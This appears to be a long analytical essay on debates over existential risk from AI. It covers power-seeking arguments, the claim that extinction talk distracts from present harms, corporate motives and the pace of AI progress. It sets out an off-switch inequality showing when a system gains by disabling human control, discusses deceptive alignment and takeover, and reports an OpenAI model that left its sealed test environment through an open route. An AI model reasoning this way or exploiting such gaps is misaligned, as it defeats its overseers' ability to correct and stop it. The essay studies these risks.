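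That inference has exceptions, such as AI's slower progress on open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues noted. If political strategy is one of those tasks, AI could become superhuman at mathematics long before it could outmanoeuvre a government. But this is only partly reassuring, since a system that was far better than people at breaking into computers and designing viruses could be extremely dangerous even if it was bad at politics. Alexander's argument therefore requires only that AI surpass people in the particular abilities that make a system dangerous, not that a general factor of intelligence exist. Researchers will learn more from measuring those abilities than from a theory of what intelligence is.

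### What thinking cannot replace

Pinker's point about observation is harder to answer by comparing models. However intelligent a system is, it can't deduce how a new virus will behave in the human body if its data fits several answers, so someone has to run an experiment. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but proving a theorem doesn't require experiments.

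Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause extinction. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing one against the best. However, Go is unusually favourable to AI because a program that knows the rules can play against itself millions of times, and each experiment uses almost no resources.

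Their other example, predicting the shapes of proteins, is more relevant to Pinker's argument. Biologists had spent decades determining these shapes in the laboratory. An AI system trained on their results then predicted the shapes of a vast number of proteins that nobody had measured. The system depended on observations, as Pinker would expect, but it got much more out of them than people had. Nobody knows how much else can be found in data that people have already collected.

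Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, since a competent person already plays perfectly, and fork design has little, since existing forks provide nearly all the value a fork can have. Weather forecasting is difficult for a different reason. Tiny disturbances grow until nobody, however clever, can predict the result.

Grace expects more headroom in tasks where the speed of thought limits people, or where they use clumsy methods, as when they multiply large numbers in their heads. She also expects more in contests, where a small advantage can decide who wins and it is always worth becoming better than the opponent. Contests matter most for existential risk, because a struggle for control of the future would be one. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

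Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace attributes human power more to shared knowledge than to individual cleverness. She imagines that Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob also benefits from institutions that let strangers work together. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Grace therefore argues that people should not expect a system slightly more intelligent than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society.

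This is a good reason to doubt that a single, modestly superhuman system could suddenly take over, but it is less reassuring about many systems working together. Developers can run many copies of a trained model, and Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating. A large enough population of such systems would have the advantages of a society as well as those of an individual.

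### Where the drive to dominate comes from

Even an AI system that could take over might have no wish to. Pinker separates intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, from the ends themselves. Humans have both intelligence and ambition because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Ancestors who gained status and resources tended to leave more descendants, who inherited some of their ambition, whereas a machine has no such ancestry. Yann LeCun makes the same argument and often points to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating one another.

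In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker joked that one advanced form of intelligence, women, had already evolved without the urge to conquer. Remarks like this are part of what angered Alexander, who accused Pinker of saying, or of boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker replied that the accusation puzzled him and that he had never criticised Alexander personally.

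Pinker also thinks designers would have to be foolish to create the danger. In the exchange with Hanania he wrote that only "a hypothetical clueless engineer" would find it natural to build an AI whose goal was to maximise its own power. He asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone, and why anyone would make it pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else.

This argument refutes the idea that intelligence automatically produces ambition. A chess program can beat every human player without any interest in playing again. But that intelligence and goals are separate is also a premise of the case for existential risk. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can accompany almost any goal. On this view, intelligence makes a machine neither cruel nor kind, so how it behaves depends on the goals it acquires.

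The contrast between evolved and designed systems is also less sharp than Pinker's argument requires. Engineers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often scheme and compete, and then strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, rather than writing its motives line by line. Unlike natural selection, training doesn't reward a model for having descendants, but a model could still pick up human ambition by imitation, or learn that gaining resources helps it score well, without any engineer intending this.

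### Why almost any goal could lead to power

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and keep running, even without an inherited or copied drive to do so. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the calculation is hard enough, the machine will do better the more of the world it turns into computers, even though the task seems harmless.

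A little arithmetic shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose that a system values finishing its task at 1 and failing at 0, and will finish unless people stop it. If it leaves its off switch alone, people will stop it with probability *p*, so its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, there is a probability *r* that they catch it and stop it anyway, and the effort costs it *c*. Its expected score is then 1 − *r* − *c*. Disabling the switch is better whenever

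*p* > *r* + *c*.

The inequality does not depend on the task. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 60%, the system does best to leave the switch alone. With the same goal, it does best to disable the switch if it becomes so capable that *r* and *c* together fall to 2%, so a system that reasons this way would behave well only while it was weak.

Grace illustrates how this produces conflict without hostility. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the energy first. Similarly, an AI system could come into conflict with people over land or electricity without having any goal that concerns people.

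Pinker's question about why an AI would want to kill everyone leaves out the possibility that killing could be a means to some other end or a side effect of pursuing it. His November essay does allow for killing as a means. It says that for extinction to occur, the AI would have to form the goal, or a subgoal, of killing every human being. He considers this one of several improbable steps.

Robbins reports that Pinker also sees AI's dependence on people as insurance against an apocalypse, because AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. Instrumental reasoning supports him, since a system that needs power stations also needs the people who operate them. According to Robbins, Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. That protection would then end once machines could maintain their own supply. Even before that, dependence protects against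 extinction better than against permanent disempowerment, because it gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive and working but no reason to leave them in charge.

Some critics reject the thesis entirely. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the thesis has always been defined too murkily to predict much about the real world, and that sweeping predictions made before any evidence exists have a very poor record. Arepo, a pseudonymous writer who admits to being no expert, quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". The argument is a reasonable warning against treating the thesis as a forecast. The inequality above shows when a calculating system would gain by resisting, but it doesn't show whether any actual system makes such calculations, or how large *p*, *r* and *c* are.

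### Systems that pursue goals only weakly

Grace raises the same problem more precisely. The argument works for a utility maximiser, a system that assigns a value to every possible outcome and always takes the action it expects to produce the most value. Such a system would take every worthwhile opportunity to gain control. No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too demanding. Real systems can only approximate one to varying degrees, and Grace asks how close they have to come before they are dangerous.

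An ordinary thermostat pursues a goal only weakly. A more capable version might also open and close the windows. A far more goal-directed system might buy research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay close to the ordinary thermostat, and she calls them "weak pseudo-agents". One might tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, without searching for new ways to make houses tidy.

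She adds that customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers are as destructive as the argument's proponents claim, slightly weaker ones should cause smaller but still expensive problems, so buyers would have a reason to avoid them long before anyone built deadly ones.

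Coherence arguments give reason to expect some pressure towards consistent preferences, but Grace doesn't think they settle the matter either. She describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Correcting inconsistencies one at a time may not make a muddled system single-minded.

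The spread of AI agents since 2022 has weakened this objection, because buyers value agents that do not give up at the first obstacle. But it has not refuted the objection, since an agent can be very persistent in repairing software and still have no goals once the repair is finished.

Grace next argues that a system's reason to seek power depends on how far ahead its goals extend. A chess player who cares most about winning a timed game shouldn't spend that time raising money to invest in better chess. Taking over the world is likewise a poor way to finish a task due this afternoon. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems that do. Grace concedes that long-term goals might emerge anyway. Companies also have a reason to give AI systems longer tasks, because an agent that can manage a project for a year is worth more than one that can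 manage it for an hour.

### Goals that are nearly right

Grace also doubts that a goal slightly different from ours must lead to disaster. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. An AI system whose values fell within that range would rule no worse than a randomly chosen human. Incentives can keep a second, wider range of values in check, just as most people with bad intentions obey the law because breaking it would leave them worse off. Grace suspects this second range is narrower for more capable beings. Still, she concludes that anyone predicting disaster has to show that AI systems' values will be too far from ours, not only that alignment will be imperfect.

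Yudkowsky argued the opposing view, that value is fragile and leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For example, a machine that understood everything about human happiness except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this is like calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. The worry about leaving out boredom came from imagining that people would write down human values by hand, which isn't how machine learning works.

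The comparison with faces is persuasive about what an AI system can know. Modern language models describe human values in great detail, and their descriptions would probably include boredom. The comparison is less persuasive about what a system will pursue, and Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation works against the sceptics on this point. A confidence trickster understands the victim's wishes very well and uses that understanding against the victim. Developers also reward models for results, which can go wrong, as when the racing-game agent drove in circles for points.

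The most serious form of this problem, which Grace acknowledges, is deceptive alignment. A system that only pretended to have the intended goals could have almost any other goals, so the reassurance about small errors would no longer apply. She thinks the errors may be very small if developers can avoid creating such a system. Neither Pinker's account of evolution nor the logic of instrumental convergence can establish whether developers can do so.

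### What each side concedes

Pinker and Alexander are closer in their views than the tone of their letters suggests. Pinker's open letter is subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive", and he calls most, but not all, of the catastrophic scenarios preposterous. Alexander accepts that AI progress must eventually level off and that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. According to Robbins, the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

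That agreement may be temporary for Alexander. Robbins reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans. He wants limits on computing power, whereas Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies legally liable for the harm they cause. Liability is a sensible remedy when victims can still sue and courts can still hear their cases. It would do nothing after a takeover, so Pinker's preference for it makes sense only if he is right that a takeover is very unlikely.

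## The view that extinction talk distracts from present harms and serves AI companies

Pinker argues that most extinction scenarios are implausible. Many other critics object to the talk of extinction itself, for two reasons. The first, the distraction argument, is that attention to extinction draws money, lawmaking and concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. The second, the commercial-motive argument, is that AI companies promote the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out rivals.

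Critics often merge the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms with the claim that it serves AI companies. Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), for example, treats warnings from AI insiders as both a demand for investment and a distraction from the damage AI is doing now. But the two claims need different evidence, because a company could exploit fear without distracting anyone, and a sincere warning could still crowd out other concerns.

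### Why attention might be scarce

Swoboda and colleagues recount that in June 2023 Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion tactic used by the same people who were investing heavily in AI. She returned to the subject in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype. She said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they want to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws.

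Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, took the same position in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", a 2023 *Scientific American* essay she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. That year, a *Nature* editorial called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

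*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the best argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Some policies also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense for keeping a system under human control, but it may hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

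Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk from AI a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they don't want research on it to stop. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, a known danger on which governments spend relatively little because it is so improbable. They also reject the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

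The comparison with asteroids depends on extinction from AI being very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. The expected harm can also be large without treating extinction as infinitely bad. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The mathematician Olle Häggström therefore treats whether the danger is real as the core issue. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The distraction argument can't settle whether she is right. If she is, money spent on existential risk could do more good elsewhere, but if she isn't, moving it would be a serious mistake.

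### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from what critics had written and told journalists. They put it roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame the public debate around future risks.
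   - Political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument depends on whether those premises, both empirical, are true. For each of the four effects, critics claim that something is happening and that extinction talk causes it, but they have usually shown only that it is happening.

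Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as public fear of extinction also grew. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both to ChatGPT, which attracted investors and frightened people. They doubt that extinction talk gave AI executives their influence, because tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing down the danger of their products. In response to the claim that companies steer debate towards the future, they note that Google's chief executive told employees that biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's own model were "unacceptable". They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

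These examples show that extinction talk has not stopped politicians from acting on present harms, but they can't show how many more such laws California would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination and useless to someone worried about a takeover. The paper has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

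### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

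Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

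The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

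| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
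| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracted people from present harms, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly more than chance. The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The studies could have missed a small effect, but they show no sign of a large one. In the June study, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

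The researchers had no obvious sympathy for AI safety advocates. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes existential risk seriously complains that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom". If Hoes was biased, it was probably towards finding that extinction talk distracts from present harms.

### What the experiment leaves open

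Five headlines are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. A more basic limitation is that a participant can raise every rating at once, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill loses that month for another. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individuals become less concerned about present harms, whereas Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes was also cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

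Häggström describes two ways institutions might respond. Suppose that attention to AI safety grows by *a*, and that attention to all of AI's effects on society grows by *t*. Attention to everything else about AI, including discrimination and privacy, then changes by

*t* − *a*.

If total attention to AI risks is fixed, every gain for AI safety is a loss for work on present harms. But alarm about extinction might make people take AI more seriously in general. If total attention grows by more than attention to safety does, present harms get more attention than before. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who examined several measures of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that work on present harms had gained substantially by the end of the year. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made all of AI more prominent, so Grunewald could not isolate the effect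 of the letters. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, calls the evidence inconclusive.

A better test would compare budgets and legislative records across places where extinction talk was common and places where it was rare. There is little American federal law to compare so far. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings meeting "political intransigence in Washington". The warnings could still have taken up hearings and political energy, but they have not led to much federal legislation.

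Advocates might not even gain much by talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to produce sustained public action. They cited evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. The study came ten months before Coxon's resignation post, so it may underestimate the effect an extinction warning can have. Still, it gives AI safety advocates a practical reason to talk about present harms.

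### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics go further and argue that work on ordinary failures would take care of existential risk too. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean familiar limits such as ignorance, bias, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, in organisations as well as individuals. A designer might train a system on bad data, a user might trust it too much, and a regulator might favour one interest over another. In a shortened form, the argument has four premises:

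1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do so anyway, whatever they think about extinction.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or a takeover.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball discusses an OpenAI model that was meant to stay in a sealed test environment but reached the data platform Hugging Face. News reports said that the model had "gone rogue". Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time had they been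 paying attention. Ball argues that talk of rogue machines directs blame away from the company.

Mitchell's explanation is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible. The model's behaviour is still relevant, because the open route would have mattered much less if the model had not used it. Engineers will make more mistakes, and the damage will depend partly on whether their systems exploit them.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, which is a judgement about what is worth doing. The second is empirical, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt it because people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough. They observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on better human judgement.

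The first premise looks empirical but risks becoming true by definition. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each act sensibly, without knowing of one another, and whose combined results are dangerous. A defender of the premise could call their failure to coordinate a frailty. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, "reduce human frailty" gives no guidance about what to do. Someone still has to find out which mistakes would be fatal, and that may require studying the scenarios that the fourth premise sets aside. Ordinary safety work also usually improves by learning from accidents, and humanity might not survive its first accident with a superintelligent system.

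### Danger as advertising

Ball's autumn essays also make a careful version of the commercial-motive argument. He argues that alarm can work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says such claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers "whether intentionally or not". Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical, and he believes that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith.

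In October, Ball developed this into a criticism of the whole debate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that it now seems to believe it too. He quotes Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists assume that the people who build AI know best, so they rarely ask how those people reached their conclusions. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger reached a figure above 10%.

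Ball is right to ask, because knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on wars, economies or government, and a probability without a method deserves little weight. But Ball also says that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" and not the numbers, and a danger is no smaller because its framing misleads people.

Dave Karpf (2026), another critic of the industry, says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings are not just marketing hype and that the people giving them believe what they say. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it.

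It is harder to establish whether fear sells AI. Jacobin remarks that the warnings haven't hurt business, but that doesn't show that they have helped. In Washington, at least, they now seem to hurt the companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the industry's leaders are turning into a "monumental political liability". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Amodei disclosed this himself, so it isn't independent evidence of his motives, but a company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning without the delay.

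### Rules that shut out rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed the company for state laws that were hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

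Sacks repeated the charge in November 2026, after Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Sacks replied that these are fixed costs, which large laboratories can afford but the makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $10 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a $10 billion company and all the revenue of a $10 million startup.

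How far this applies to Amodei's plan depends on who would have to comply. A law that exempted small models would spare most startups. But VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have an argument against broad exemptions, since users can download some small models and remove their safeguards. The waiting period fits Sacks's description less well than the audits do, because it would mainly affect the leading laboratories, which use their newest models to develop stronger ones.

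Sacks also says that companies that want to slow down should simply do so. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. This is a fair test of sincerity but a hard one, because a company that stops alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival. That is why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

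Gebru also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but she thinks the companies want to police themselves, whereas Sacks thinks they want expensive rules. Both think companies should remain liable for the harm their products cause. Others share the worry about capture. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

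The companies' conduct supports this last concern better than it supports the idea of a plot. They have called for binding rules, but in September 2026 they also signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. OpenAI publicly opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A company would have had little reason to oppose strict regulation if it had invented the danger to obtain it, but it might well ask for regulation in general and fight particular laws if it took the danger seriously and also wanted to protect its profits.

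### Who was worried before there was money in it

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all the stories about corporate plots. His first reply is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those who have them. He cites a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI. Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Bengio, who worked at a university, became an activist. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The survey is much better evidence on this point, because three people are too few to show a pattern, and Altman and Amodei voice the fear while running much larger companies than LeCun's.

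Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such cases are strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, since people who leave a company without fears about AI rarely announce it.

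He also replies that company leaders held these views before they had companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while an employee at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer, and hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate. Years before he had a company to protect, he favoured something very close to the policy that Sacks now calls a cartel.

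Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, fits the pattern less well. Alexander quotes a former adviser who recalled that when colleagues proposed a coalition of laboratories in 2017 to prevent a "catastrophic" race, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In November 2026, Brockman and Altman jointly called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. New evidence may have changed Brockman's mind, or he may have found it useful to sound worried. Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he did not invent the fear to sell Claude, but it doesn't rule out commercial influence on how Anthropic presents it today.

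Alexander adds that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The results so far support him. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for regulation, in September 2026, Congress had passed no new laws. But the lack of new laws doesn't prove that no company tried such a plot, and companies do sometimes pursue foolish strategies.

Even a proven commercial motive would say little about the danger itself, because a warning can be both self-serving and true. Vaccine makers profit when people fear measles, and measles is still dangerous. A motive matters only because it changes how much a warning counts as evidence. In terms of odds,

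odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% gives it odds of 1 to 9. If companies are three times as likely to warn of extinction when the danger is real as when it is not, a warning raises those odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. If they would issue the same warning in either case, the estimate stays at 10%. A reader who completely distrusts the companies therefore has reason to ignore their warnings and look for evidence elsewhere. A warning would justify a lower estimate only if companies were more likely to issue one when the danger is not real.

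## Whether AI is advancing fast enough for the danger to arise

Readers can judge how quickly AI models are improving without relying on what AI companies say about extinction. The speed matters because the case for existential risk is about systems that outperform people, so a sceptic can set that case aside for now by arguing that such systems are far off. Some sceptics expect present methods to stall below the human level. Others expect steady progress that is too slow to justify alarm. Still others accept that human researchers will keep improving AI but deny that AI can speed up its own improvement.

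### The expected plateau

The most familiar evidence that present methods will stall comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's expert panel worried that AI systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a humanlike structured memory of past events.

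That question was about methods, not dates. A researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 would be among the 76%. The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become less clear since AAAI prepared its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Developers were then only starting to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. It is hard to say whether the models of late 2026 use scaled-up versions of the methods of that period or something new, so the majority could be right even if AGI is close.

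### What a scaling law implies

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a paper from the University of Tunis, uses findings from AI research to argue against an intelligence explosion. El Louadi counted "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since I. J. Good described the idea. He argued that human researchers had conceived every major advance of the previous three years, and that gains from self-improvement experiments were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two. His main evidence is that AI progress follows smooth scaling laws.

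A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's errors shrink as developers use more resources to train it. Researchers usually measure those errors by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is low if it gives a high probability to the piece that actually follows. In simplified form,

loss = *E* + *k* ÷ *C*ᵃ

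where *C* is the computing power that goes into training, *E* is the unpredictability that no model could remove, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose that *a* is 0.05. Ten times as much computing power then removes only about 11% of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about a million times as much. El Louadi is right that this means steeply diminishing returns.

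A smooth scaling law is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because the law relates loss to computing power, whereas an explosion is about how fast models improve over time. Better training methods let the same chips achieve more. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, according to the three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If AI researchers cut that to two months, models would improve far faster, although each method could still follow a smooth scaling law.

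El Louadi also presents a chart in which loss declines steadily from 2012 to 2025 without accelerating. He calls this line "observed", but he calculated the losses from the growth in computing power using a scaling law rather than measuring them, so the line could not have shown any acceleration that came from better methods. In another chart, research spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falls from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

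Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so someone tracking only the loss would have thought that progress had stopped.

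### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts from early 2025 seem to have underestimated AI progress, which is evidence against the sceptics' claim that people overestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, so he is not a neutral judge, but he scored his own forecasts too and found them too cautious. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Most other forecasters had expected even less progress than he did.

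| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert three hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical prediction | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
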